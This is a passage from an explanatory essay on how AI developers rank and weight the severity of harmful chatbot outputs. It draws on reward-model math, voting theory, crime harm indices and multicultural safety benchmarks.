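| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

An algorithm adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss. If 88 of 100 raters call the script worse, the best score difference is about 2. If all 100 do, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference is best. The final difference then depends on when developers stop training and whether they penalise large scores.

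The gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters choose one harm as worse than the other, not how many times worse they think it is. The same is true of Thurstone's scale of crimes.

A more basic problem is that raters usually compare answers to the same prompt. They might compare the scam script with the sales pitch, but not with an answer about explosives. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of the two answers compared, so adding 5 to the score of every answer about explosives would leave the loss unchanged. These comparisons therefore don't determine how a scam ranks against a bomb recipe.

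In practice, a reward model is a single neural network that scores every prompt, so training on one prompt affects its scores for others. Ji and colleagues also added terms to the loss that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, which gives all prompts a common zero point. They report that the cost model's scores matched people's safety grades well. This suggests a common scale can emerge, but the loss does not directly rank harmful answers to different prompts against each other.

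### Learning how much worse

Raters can also say how much better one answer is than another. Developers have often handled such ratings with fixed adjustments. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, tried requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when raters called one "significantly better" than when they called it "slightly better". But the developers had to choose the size of each gap themselves.

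*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model learn the boundaries between ratings. The data has seven ratings, from -3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better), so the model learns six thresholds that divide the possible score gaps into seven ranges, one for each rating.

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A score gap of 2 falls in the range for "better", but raters vary, so the model assigns some probability to every rating.

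| Rating | Predicted chance at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 27% |
| Better | 35% |
| Slightly better | 20% |
| About equal | 11% |
| Any degree of worse | 8% |

The loss is again -ln(p), where p is now the probability of the exact rating the rater gave. A rating of "slightly better" pulls the two scores closer together, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model they move further apart each time a rater chooses the same answer.

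On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this method made 282 errors and ordinary Bradley–Terry training made 433. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average "error severity" fell by 87%, from 3.827 to 0.501. This measures how much higher the model scored the worse answer, not how severe a harm is. By this measure, scoring a polite answer far below a slightly less polite one is a more severe error than narrowly preferring a bomb recipe to a refusal.

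Part of the 87% fall may also come from a change of scale. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would cut its average error margin by 90% without correcting any errors. The new method penalises large thresholds, which keeps the scores small. The drop from 433 errors to 282 is more convincing, because rescaling can't change the number of errors.

On the benchmark's safety questions, whether the method beat older ones depended on the underlying language model. With Llama, its best-performing version was 89.7% accurate, compared with 88.5% for the best older method. With Mistral, the same version was 70.8% accurate, compared with 82.4% for the best older method.

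The method also worked well with some inaccurate ratings. When the researchers moved every rating one step up or down at random, average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But because these shifts went in both directions equally often, the test doesn't show what would happen if raters in one country consistently chose stronger words than raters in another, as the surveys of online harassment suggest they might.

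Developers could learn more from graded comparisons about how much worse one harm is than another. But the ratings in this study measured the overall quality of answers, so the study doesn't show that the method learns a better severity ranking.

### Pooling raters

Reward models normally don't receive information about who made each judgment. If 60% of raters call A worse than B, the data looks the same whether everyone is unsure or two groups firmly disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the model's input.

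They tested the effect with a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the trained models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the unsafe answer in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained only on the helpfulness choices did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both sets, without labels to distinguish them, preferred the unsafe answer in 25.1% of pairs, a compromise that matched neither group's preferences.

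Pooling distorts the ranking less when disagreements are random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order matches the order of average severity if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every harm and are independent of each other. The simple model of the Baltimore ratings, with a shared part and unrelated personal parts, can meet these conditions. They are not met when a whole group ranks one type of harm differently, as Kuwaitis did with offences against morals.

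Sometimes no single set of scores can represent the majority's view. Suppose three groups of equal size rank sexual content (A), drug advice (B) and racist insults (C) as follows.

| Group | Most severe | Middle | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 consider A worse than B, groups 1 and 2 consider B worse than C, and groups 2 and 3 consider C worse than A. These two-to-one majorities form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

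The Bradley–Terry model predicts a two-to-one majority when two scores differ by ln(2), or about 0.69. Fitting all three majorities would require A to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three harms the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. The model would give the same scores if every rater thought the harms were equally severe, even though none of these raters thinks so.

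*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that, as the number of raters grows, majority preferences almost certainly contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. That result is for general preferences, whereas raters' severity judgments have much in common. If raters deviate from the shared ranking at random, the majority in a large group will follow that ranking, without circles. Circles are more plausible among contested harms of similar average severity, when groups have different priorities.

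### Why pooled scores follow a Borda count

Pooled scores can contradict the majority even when majority judgments don't form a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks items by a voting rule called the Borda count. For severity, a harm's Borda count is the share of comparisons in which raters judge it worse, averaged over all the other harms.

Suppose three of five raters rank the harms A, B, C from most to least severe, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the scores that fit these choices best, with A set to 0.

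| Harm | Called worse than A | Called worse than B | Called worse than C | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | -1.24 |

Most raters consider A worse than B and worse than C, but B gets the highest score because everyone considers it worse than C.

At the best fit, the model's average predicted chance that a harm is called worse must equal the actual average, because otherwise changing that harm's score would reduce the loss. A harm with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the harms in the same order as the actual averages, which are the Borda counts.

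*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives another proof of the result. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, an even mix of pairs, and a separate score for each item that can take any value. Real reward models meet these conditions only approximately.

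The order of two harms can therefore depend on which other harms are on the list. If C is removed from the example, A scores 0.41 more than B, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. Suppose the list contains four almost identical versions of A, and raters split evenly when comparing one version with another. Each version of A now has a Borda count of 54%, and B has 52%, so A moves to the top. Halpern and colleagues note that chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity.

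The order also depends on how developers clean the data. Many replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then follows the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that ranks items by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the model ranks A above B, the reverse of their order when the split votes are kept.

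Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the three raters who put A first falsely rank B as the least severe, B's count falls from 70% to 40%, and A comes first. A group could therefore move its own priority to the top while ranking that harm honestly.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 80 raters score a slur 4 and a vulgar joke 5 for severity, while the 20 raters whom the slur targets score it 10 and the joke 5. The slur has the higher average, 5.2 against 5. But if the same raters only choose which is worse, 80% pick the joke, so the Bradley–Terry model scores the joke as more severe.

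Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average severity from comparisons alone. A developer who switches from ratings to comparisons may therefore get a different ranking from the same raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't consider averages always better, however, since averaging lets a few people with extreme views have a large influence.

Small differences in severity scores can greatly change which answers a chatbot gives. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning for chatbots, training multiplies the chance of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reward and β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. B scored 0.31 more than A for severity. If the reward is the severity score with its sign reversed, β is 10, and the two answers were equally likely before training, A becomes about 21 times as likely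 as B, even though most raters consider A worse.

A reward model may misorder two harms even when every rater agrees on which is worse. If the model could set each item's score independently, the harm that everyone considers worse would always score higher. Real reward models calculate scores from shared features, so improving the fit for one pair can worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models of this kind will reverse a pair on which every rater agrees. The proof does not show that this happens often.

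### Have reward models been tested for a consistent order?

A reward model might rank fraud above drug advice in one wording and below it in another. *reWordBench* (2025) tested this sensitivity by rewording or otherwise altering the items in RewardBench. Ranking accuracy fell substantially even with more natural changes, and sometimes fell below chance with changes designed to cause errors. Training a model to give similar scores to paraphrases also made it more robust to other changes.

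*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) uses a stricter measure for reward models that score a robot's progress on a task. It counts how often the same behaviour gets a failing score with one description of the robot's goal and a successful score with an equivalent description. Researchers could use the same measure to check whether paraphrasing a harmful answer moves it from "severe" to "minor".

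Some studies test the order of harms, but with fixed wording. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* reports that its model was the most accurate of those compared at picking the less serious violation. However, the researchers say they tested whether the model had learned the intended order, not whether it would generalise to pairs made in a completely different way.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) evaluates reward models on separate dimensions and includes a harm scale from 0 to 3, with definitions that closely match those in PKU-SafeRLHF. A model that does well on such a scale has learned those definitions, which may not match the public's ranking.

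*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) studies language models as judges rather than reward models. Its human raters ranked three models' answers to each prompt from least to most harmful, with no ties among harmful answers. The paper's verdict on the AI judges is its subtitle, "We are Not There Yet". Like most training data, these rankings compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't show how a judge would rank a scam against a slur.

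None of these studies tests whether a reward model keeps a fixed list of harms in the same order when each one is reworded or translated. A simple test would be to write each of 20 harmful answers in several ways, have fluent speakers translate them, score every version, and count the pairs whose order changes between versions.

A translation can change how bad something sounds, so people would need to rank the same translations as the reward model. Language made little difference, however, to how Canadian students ranked thefts and violence. If the model reversed many more pairs than people did, the cause would be the model rather than a cultural difference in how people judge harm.

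## Is a stable order enough to set severity weights?

Even if a reward model ranked harms in the same order in every wording and language, the developer would still have to decide how much each harm should count. The order places severe failures above moderate ones, but it doesn't determine how many moderate failures are as bad as one severe failure. Severity weights set that number, and two developers who agree on the order can choose very different weights.

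Suppose two models each fail 20 times on a safety test. Model X has 20 moderate failures, while model Y has 3 severe failures and 17 minor ones. The table shows the sum of the severity weights for each model's failures.

| Weights (minor, moderate, severe) | Model X | Model Y | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 40 | 26 | Y |
| 1, 8, 24 | 160 | 89 | Y |
| 1, 10, 100 | 200 | 317 | X |

The order of the harms is the same in every row, but the safer model changes. Two countries could therefore have a rank correlation of 1 and still disagree about which model to release.

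Both models failed 20 times, so adding the same amount to every weight would raise both totals equally, and only the gaps between the weights affect which model looks worse. Model Y looks worse if the gap between moderate and severe is more than 17/3 (about 5.7) times the gap between minor and moderate. This ratio is 1, 2.3 and 10 in the three rows. People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on whether the true ratio is above or below 5.7.

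If the models had failed different numbers of times, the zero point would matter too. The weights would then have to form a ratio scale, which is harder to justify than an interval scale.

### When the order is enough

Sometimes the choice of weights makes no difference. If one model has no more failures than another at or above each severity level, it does at least as well under any weights that increase with severity. This condition is a version of stochastic dominance. In this example, model P meets it relative to model Q.

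| Failures | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 | 8 |
| Moderate | 5 | 6 |
| Severe | 2 | 3 |
| Minor or worse | 17 | 17 |
| Moderate or worse | 7 | 9 |

Model P has more minor failures than Q, but its total is lower under all three sets of weights used above: 26 against 29, 98 against 128, and 260 against 368.

To see why this always works, call the weights a, b and c, from minor to severe. Every failure adds at least a to the total. Every moderate or severe failure adds a further b - a, and every severe failure adds c - b on top of that. So

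total = a × (all failures) + (b - a) × (moderate or worse) + (c - b) × (severe)

None of the three multipliers is negative, because the weights start above zero and increase. So if one model has no more failures than another in any of the three counts, its total can't be higher. The same argument works for any number of levels.

If each model does better on at least one count, which one looks worse depends on the weights. Model X has fewer severe failures than Y (0 against 3) but more failures that are moderate or worse (20 against 3). Y looks worse if the step in weight from moderate to severe is large enough, and X does if the step from minor to moderate is large enough.

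The condition also depends on people agreeing on each failure's severity level. If one group ranks racist insults above drug advice and another ranks them below, a model might meet the condition for only one group. Small counts can also mislead. If two models are equally likely to fail severely and a test finds three severe failures between them, all three will come from the same model a quarter of the time.

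### Weights from prison sentences and surveys

Police forces face the same problem when they compare districts with different mixes of crime. Some use a crime harm index, which weights each offence by how harmful it is. In *Working Paper on the Development of the Queensland Crime Harm Index*, Ransley and Murphy (2024) review how researchers have chosen the weights.

Many crime indices base their severity weights on prison sentences. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index multiplies the number of offences of each type by the days in prison that sentencing guidelines in England and Wales recommend for a first-time offender. Canada's index combines how often courts imprison people for an offence with the average length of the sentence. The criminologist Ratcliffe built an index from the gravity scores in Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines.

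These indices space offences very differently. Ratcliffe's weights run from 1 to 15, and Canada's from 7 to 7,042. A homicide counts the same as two robberies in Ratcliffe's index and 12 in Canada's. If one district has one homicide and another has five robberies, the first is worse by Canada's index and the second is worse by Ratcliffe's, although both rank homicide above robbery.

Supporters of sentence-based weights argue that an index should be cheap to maintain, reliable and acceptable to the public. Sentencing guidelines already exist, and the Cambridge index uses their recommendation for a first-time offender, which avoids the effect of criminal records on actual sentences. New Zealand's index reduces that effect by using a sentence near the low end of the range for each offence.

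However, prison sentences also reflect political and historical decisions, and Ransley and Murphy found little evidence that they match the public's views. Days in prison form a ratio scale only for punishment. A crime that carries a ten-year sentence may not be twice as harmful as one that carries five years.

Queensland police wanted an index that reflected the community's views, and Australian states had no sentencing guidelines to copy. So the researchers surveyed 2,000 residents and 1,138 police staff about how harmful different crimes are, and used the answers to weight 33 broad types of crime. They included police staff partly to offset the influence of media coverage on the public. Critics of such surveys also say they are expensive and that respondents may confuse harmfulness with wrongfulness.

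Ransley and Murphy expect the survey's results to last because earlier studies found that people agree about the seriousness of crimes. But those studies mainly found agreement on the order of crimes, and an index also depends on the gaps between the crimes' severity scores. In the American trial of 1977, the gaps changed with the rating scale even when the order hardly changed. A new survey could therefore confirm the order of the 33 types of crime and still change which districts look worst.

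The same caution applies to *Conjoint Analysis of Crime Rankings*, in which the criminologist Wheeler matched crimes from the 1977 national survey with Ratcliffe's index. Wheeler found the two "fairly correlated" and concluded that police analysts could reasonably use either. But Wheeler had first converted each respondent's scores into ranks, which discards the distances between the scores. The result suggests that the public and the guidelines order crimes similarly, but not that they would weight them similarly.

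Weights can also come from costs, such as the cost to the police. But Wheeler points out that many large forces spend almost no time on vehicle break-ins, so these crimes would get a weight near zero, and the public would probably disagree. Victims' judgments could provide another set of weights, but Roebuck writes in *A Statistical Exploration of Factors Important to Victims when Judging Crime Seriousness* that researchers have very rarely considered them.

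No sentencing guidelines cover chatbot outputs. A developer could weight each output by the sentence for the crime it might assist, but advice on committing fraud would then count as much as a completed fraud, even if nobody acted on the advice. Careless medical advice might have no matching crime.

### Choosing weights that give stable results

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical benchmark that tests AI models on cases based on real questions doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. A model makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a needed one. The main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24, which come from neither court sentences nor surveys.

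The researchers found these weights by searching a grid of combinations. They ranked the AI models under each combination and checked how much the ranking changed between neighbouring combinations. They chose the lowest weights for which Kendall's tau between neighbouring rankings reached 0.95. At that level, about one pair of models in 40 changes order.

This method makes the ranking less sensitive to small, arbitrary changes in the weights, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In the example of models X and Y, Y looks safer with weights of 1, 8 and 24, while X looks safer with weights of 1, 10 and 100, and small changes to either set don't alter the result. Very steep weights also tend to give stable rankings, because the results then depend almost entirely on severe errors. Wu and colleagues avoided that extreme by choosing the lowest weights that met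 their target.

When weights are steep, it matters more which errors count as severe. In this benchmark, an error counts as severe only if all three doctors rate it that way, and otherwise it drops a level. One doctor's disagreement can cut its weight from 24 to 8. If each doctor independently had an 80% chance of rating an error as severe, all three would do so 51% of the time. Wu and colleagues adopted the strict rule because they consider judgments of severe harm inherently noisy.

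They also report the share of cases that contained a potentially severe error, which doesn't depend on the weights and ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. Readers who would choose other weights can still use these figures if they accept the definition of "severe".

### Can developers avoid weights?

One way to avoid weights is to report only the worst harm. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, had AI judges score answers to patients' questions from 0 to 5 for six kinds of risky language, including dosages and overconfident claims. Doshi used the highest score as an answer's overall risk, rather than the sum, because "severity is ordinal, not additive", and separately counted how many of the six kinds appeared.

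An order is enough to identify the worst harm in an answer, but judging a whole model by its worst harm works badly. A model that fails severely once in a million answers would be rated worse than one that fails moderately in every answer. In a large enough test, nearly every model would have at least one severe failure, so comparing their worst harms would no longer distinguish them.

Doshi applies the rule only to single answers. To compare models, the study averages the scores over three judges and 200 questions, giving results between 1.24 and 1.43 for six models. Averaging assumes equal steps between levels, which the rule was meant to avoid. Reporting the share of answers at or above each level would use only the order and would show whether any model dominates another.

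Equal steps also return in the measure that Vei and colleagues meant to base on order alone. Its formula places M severity levels at heights of 1/M, 2/M and so on, up to 1, and calculates the area under a curve through those points. If straight lines join the points, the area is

(average level - 0.5) / M

where the levels are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. With three levels, model X's failures would score 0.50 and model Y's 0.27. These scores will always rank models in the same way as their average failure under weights of 1, 2 and 3.

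### Are two thefts twice as serious as one?

Adding up weighted failures also assumes that 20 moderate failures are 20 times as bad as one. Criminologists call this assumption additivity and have argued about it since the 1960s. The Bureau of Justice Statistics describes two British studies that asked people to compare two offences of the same type with just one.

| Study | People | Less than twice as serious | Twice as serious | More than twice as serious |
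|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pease, Ireson and Thorpe, 1974 | 286 | 48.2% | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Wagner and Pease, 1978 | 222 | 75.2% | 18% | 6.8% |

Wagner and Pease concluded that seriousness is not additive, but a 1975 study by Wellford and Wiatrowski had suggested that it is. In that study, 118 students in Florida scored events with several parts, and their scores correlated at 0.969 with the sums of the scores for the separate parts.

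But a high correlation doesn't prove additivity. If every event scored exactly half the sum of its parts, the correlation would still be 1. Some of the published scores are also far from the sum of their parts. Relative to the least serious event, one event scored 16.3 when students judged it as a whole and 37.3 when the researchers added up its parts. The American and British studies also addressed different questions, since combining different harms in one event is not the same as repeating an offence.

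The 1977 national survey allowed a similar check on thefts combined with other crimes. A kidnapping with a $1,000 ransom scored 24.5, while the separate scores for kidnapping and theft add up to about 28. Money generally added less to the score when the other crime was serious. In the researchers' fitted curves, raising the amount stolen from $10 to $10,000 adds about 10 points to the score for a simple theft, but only 5 if the victim is also hospitalized. For minor injuries and trespassing, the sum of the separate scores was slightly lower than the score for the combined crime.

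The survey's researchers considered the error small in practice because violent crimes rarely involve large thefts. In a set of Philadelphia records, no offence with both injury and theft involved $10,000 or more. This reasoning is less reassuring for AI developers, who may have to add up thousands of repeated failures rather than two or three parts of one crime.

People's judgments can depart even further from additivity. Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* describes experiments by Nordgren and McDonnell in which 60 participants considered a financial adviser's betrayal of clients a less serious crime when it had 30 victims than when it had three. In the 1977 survey, people judged a bombing more serious when it killed more people, but seriousness rose far less than in proportion to the number of deaths.

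If each repeated failure adds less to total severity than the one before, the model that looks safer can change even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the total severity of failures at one level grows with the square root of their number, so four failures count twice as much as one. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, model X scores 8 × √20, or about 36, and model Y scores 24 × √3 + √17, or about 46. X now looks safer, although simple addition with the same weights favoured Y.

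A developer shouldn't necessarily copy people's judgments about how harms add up. A respondent may think that a thief who steals twice is not twice as wicked, but the second victim loses as much as the first. When a chatbot gives fraud advice to 20 users, there could be 20 separate victims, which is a good reason to add the harms. Whether harms to different people should add up is an ethical question, and surveys can show only whether the resulting totals match public opinion.

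### Allocating resources and fixing penalties

Miethe thought the kind of agreement needed depends on how people will use the ratings. Agreement on the order of crimes is "probably sufficient" for allocating police or prosecutors, but turning ratings into legal penalties would work best if people also agreed on the scores. Miethe considered both uses premature until researchers understood what influences the ratings.

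The first claim holds if allocating resources means deciding which case to handle next. A detective with a murder and a burglary to investigate needs only the order. But a police chief who divides officers between a district with one homicide and a district with five robberies needs weights, and the indices from Canada and Pennsylvania would rank the two districts in opposite orders.

The second claim may require too little of the ratings. Even if everyone in Baltimore had rated fraud 6 and murder 9, those ratings would not determine how many years in prison either crime deserves. Miethe acknowledged that it was unclear how to convert ratings into penalties.

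A safety team with 500 failed test answers can sort them by severity and start at the top. An order is enough for this, and small mistakes do little damage because the pairs that people reverse are mostly close in severity. The team needs weights to choose between fixing one severe failure and fixing ten moderate ones, or between releasing model X and model Y, unless one option dominates the other.

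Training penalties require even more information. Suppose a full answer to a certain kind of chemistry question earns 1 point for helpfulness, a refusal earns 0, and 5% of full answers are serious violations. If the penalty for a violation is 10, full answers earn an average of 1 - 0.5, or 0.5, so training favours answering. If the penalty is 30, they earn an average of 1 - 1.5, or -0.5, so training favours refusing. Both penalties could be higher than the penalty for an insult, so the order of harms doesn't determine whether the chatbot answers.

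Knowing the ratios between harms' severities wouldn't be enough either. Tripling every weight doesn't change how models X and Y compare, because both totals triple. But tripling every penalty in training can make a chatbot refuse chemistry questions it would otherwise answer. A developer therefore also has to decide how much helpfulness to give up to avoid a given harm, and that can't be determined from surveys of severity alone.

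The developer also cannot set every penalty high to be safe. Wu and colleagues calculated that a doctor receiving no advice and doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any AI model they evaluated.

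## Can safety training accommodate different severity rankings?

A reward model that gives each answer a single score can apply only one severity ranking, even if the chatbot's users have several. In the survey of Facebook users in eight countries, for example, Egyptian participants ranked sexual content well above drugs and other regulated goods, and Vietnamese participants did the reverse. A developer who serves both countries has four main options.

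| Option | How the chatbot would treat sexual content and drug advice |
|---|---|
| One ranking for everyone | The same harm is worse in both countries, so one country gets an order it rejects |
| A few broad levels | Both harms share a level and carry the same penalty |
| A written local policy | Sexual content is worse in Egypt, and drug advice is worse in Vietnam |
| Predictions for individuals or groups | The order depends on who is using the chatbot |

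A single ranking is the easiest to build and check, and it works well for harms that nearly everyone considers grave. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) criticises it as "one-size-fits-all", because social norms differ between regions and users have different safety needs.

### Broad levels

A developer can sort harms into a few levels and leave them unranked within each level. Suppose raters in three countries rank six outputs as follows, from most to least severe.

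| Place | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapon help | Weapon help | Weapon help |
| 2 | Fraud advice | Sexual content | Drug advice |
| 3 | Drug advice | Fraud advice | Sexual content |
| 4 | Sexual content | Drug advice | Fraud advice |
| 5 | Insult | Insult | Spam |
| 6 | Spam | Spam | Insult |

The three countries share a boundary wherever their lists have the same harms above it, which happens after first place and after fourth place. This puts weapon help in the highest level, fraud advice, drug advice and sexual content in the middle level, and insults and spam in the lowest. The levels preserve the order of 11 of the 15 pairs of harms, and the three countries agree on all 11. In each of the other four pairs, one country disagrees with the other two. A majority vote couldn't have ranked the middle level, because its two-to-one majorities form a cycle in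 which each harm ranks above one of the others and below the other.

The drawback is that the levels leave out views that people may hold strongly. People in Country 2 might consider sexual content far worse than drug advice, but the chatbot would avoid both equally. Levels also don't help raters rank moderately severe harms against each other, which is where raters most need guidance.

Real lists rarely divide this neatly, because severity tends to change gradually. Suppose 21 harms are spaced a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so close that groups often disagree about which of two neighbours is worse. If the developer merged each harm with its neighbours, all 21 would end up in one level, although hardly anyone would confuse the mildest with the gravest. The developer therefore has to cut the list somewhere, and any cut separates two harms of almost equal severity. If the severity weights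 rise steeply between levels, one of those harms would count far more than the other.

There is some evidence that countries agree on coarse divisions, such as safe versus unsafe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) grouped countries by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. It identified items that most people in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. These made up 11% to 14% of the items in five datasets, but only two of the 66 items in the Facebook survey.

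That 3% is encouraging for a two-level division, but it understates disagreement because it leaves out items that two groups would call unsafe and a third would not. The researchers also had to raise the cut-off for the Facebook survey, because every item counted as unsafe with a lower one. Agreement about one boundary doesn't show that countries would agree about a second or third.

### A ranking that follows a written policy

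*Controllable Safety Alignment* proposed training chatbots to follow written safety rules that a developer can change without retraining. Its benchmark, CoSApien, includes a game company's policy that allows hateful remarks about nationalities in war stories but bans those about race, religion or sex.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* extends this idea to the reward model. Its Configurable Safety Reward Model takes a policy, a conversation and the chatbot's latest answer, then scores how safe the answer is under that policy. The researchers used five steps to produce training examples of stricter and looser rules about the same harm.

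1. A language model lists subcategories of a harm, such as severed body parts under violence. It adds another if the list fails to cover a harmful conversation.
2. A language model picks the most severe subcategory, then the most severe of those left, until it has ranked them all.
3. A language model writes a series of guidelines. One bans only the top subcategory, the next bans the top two, and so on.
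4. A safety classifier applies the guidelines to real conversations. The researchers keep a pair of guidelines only if the stricter one catches nearly everything the looser one catches.
5. The reward model learns to give an answer a lower safety score under the stricter guideline than under the looser one.

The test in step 4 requires 95% confidence that the stricter guideline flags more than 95% of the conversations the looser one flags. If the looser guideline flags 100 conversations, the stricter one has to flag at least 99 of them.

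However, this test measures only how strict the guidelines are, not which harms are worse. Suppose the language model had ranked insults above severed limbs. One guideline would ban insults, and the next would ban both insults and severed limbs. The second would still be stricter, so the pair could pass the test. The researchers argue that mistakes in the order therefore can't produce wrong training labels. But the order, which comes from a language model rather than from surveyed people, determines which combinations of rules the reward model is trained on.

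Two of the researchers inspected 100 pairs that had passed the test and found that 85% had the intended order of strictness. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other 15% may have passed partly because two equally strict guidelines can also pass the test, since each catches everything the other does.

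Saakyan and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that a model's severity ranking matches opinion in different countries. They had four fairly small language models predict whether most raters in each group of countries would call an item unsafe. On the one test dataset that covered all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe".

### Does the reward model follow the policy?

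On CoSApien, the Configurable Safety Reward Model had an F1 score of 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. The F1 score combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. On DynaBench, a benchmark with longer and more complicated policies, the model scored 75.8%, compared with 73.4% for the ordinary Llama model it was built from, a difference that may be due to chance.

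The model was less accurate at telling which of two guidelines an answer violates more seriously. It chose correctly in 78% of pairs from one dataset and 65% from another, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Leaving a rule out of the policy also has much less effect than explicitly permitting what the rule forbids. In a test on answers that each broke a single rule, the model labeled 84% of them unsafe when the policy included that rule. Deleting the rule lowered this to about 72%, and replacing it with explicit permission lowered it to about 14%. A country whose policy doesn't mention a harm would therefore mostly get the model's built-in judgment of it.

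Contradictory rules have unpredictable effects. When a policy both banned and allowed the same content, the model still flagged 83% of answers about financial crime but only 9% of privacy violations. A developer who combines a company's rules with a country's laws could easily create such contradictions.

The researchers also used the reward model to train a small chatbot for an Arab book publisher. With one training method, this chatbot scored 0.77 for safety under the publisher's policy and 4.75 for helpfulness. A chatbot trained with the ordinary Llama model as its reward model scored 0.92 and 3.80. The first chatbot had the higher combined score on the benchmark (3.60 against 3.48), but a publisher who cared mainly about the policy would prefer the second. Each policy needed its own training run, so a configurable reward model doesn't by itself produce one chatbot that adapts to every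 country.

Local people don't necessarily write a "local" policy. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African settings, GPT-5 used details such as the country and topic to write five to eight rules for each query.

### Acceptable in one place but not another

Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) relied on regional experts and raters to create the test cases in *Pluralis v0.1*. The benchmark has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, in eight languages. Each prompt combines a short text with an image, and both look harmless on their own.

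In one example, a user asks about packing an e-cigarette for a trip. Encouraging this would be acceptable in most countries but unsafe in Singapore, Taiwan or India, where the law restricts importing or using e-cigarettes. In another, a user asks about giving someone a clock. Encouraging the gift would be safe but culturally inappropriate, because in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Raters judge safety and appropriateness separately, so a breach of etiquette doesn't have to count as a danger.

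Both judgments also have a five-level severity scale, with serious violations of local law at the top. In one example, a chatbot tells someone in Taiwan that a pit bull can make a wonderful companion. The answer gets a 5 on both scales, and a 5 on the safety scale also covers lethal harm. Pluralis can therefore show that an answer is unacceptable in Taiwan, but not that people there consider it as bad as an answer that could kill someone.

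Even a label from local raters may not reflect local agreement. Agreement between raters, on a scale like kappa's, was between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. It was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but this doesn't show a national consensus, because the Bangladeshi raters were three volunteers trained for the task, and Singapore's Malay and Tamil rating groups left out Chinese Singaporeans, the country's largest ethnic group. In India, all eight people who rated Hindi or Tamil answers were Hindu.

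An automated judge cannot yet replace these raters either. Parrish and colleagues' judge missed about two-thirds of the violations that people had found in chatbots that rarely broke the rules.

### Predicting one person's ratings

A developer could predict what each user considers harmful instead of choosing one ranking for a whole country. Li and colleagues tested this with their 100 American raters. They trained models on ratings of 100 requests, then used them to predict each person's ratings of the other 50.

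| Model | Information about ratings | Average error, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | None | 38.6 |
| SafetyAnalyst | Average ratings | 36.1 |
| SafetyAnalyst | The person's own ratings | 31.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Average ratings | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | A summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | The person's own ratings | 19.6 |

SafetyAnalyst predicts a request's possible harms and benefits, and the researchers adjusted how much each one counted. For the summary of values, GPT-4.1 used a person's 100 ratings to describe their apparent beliefs, then made its predictions from that description.

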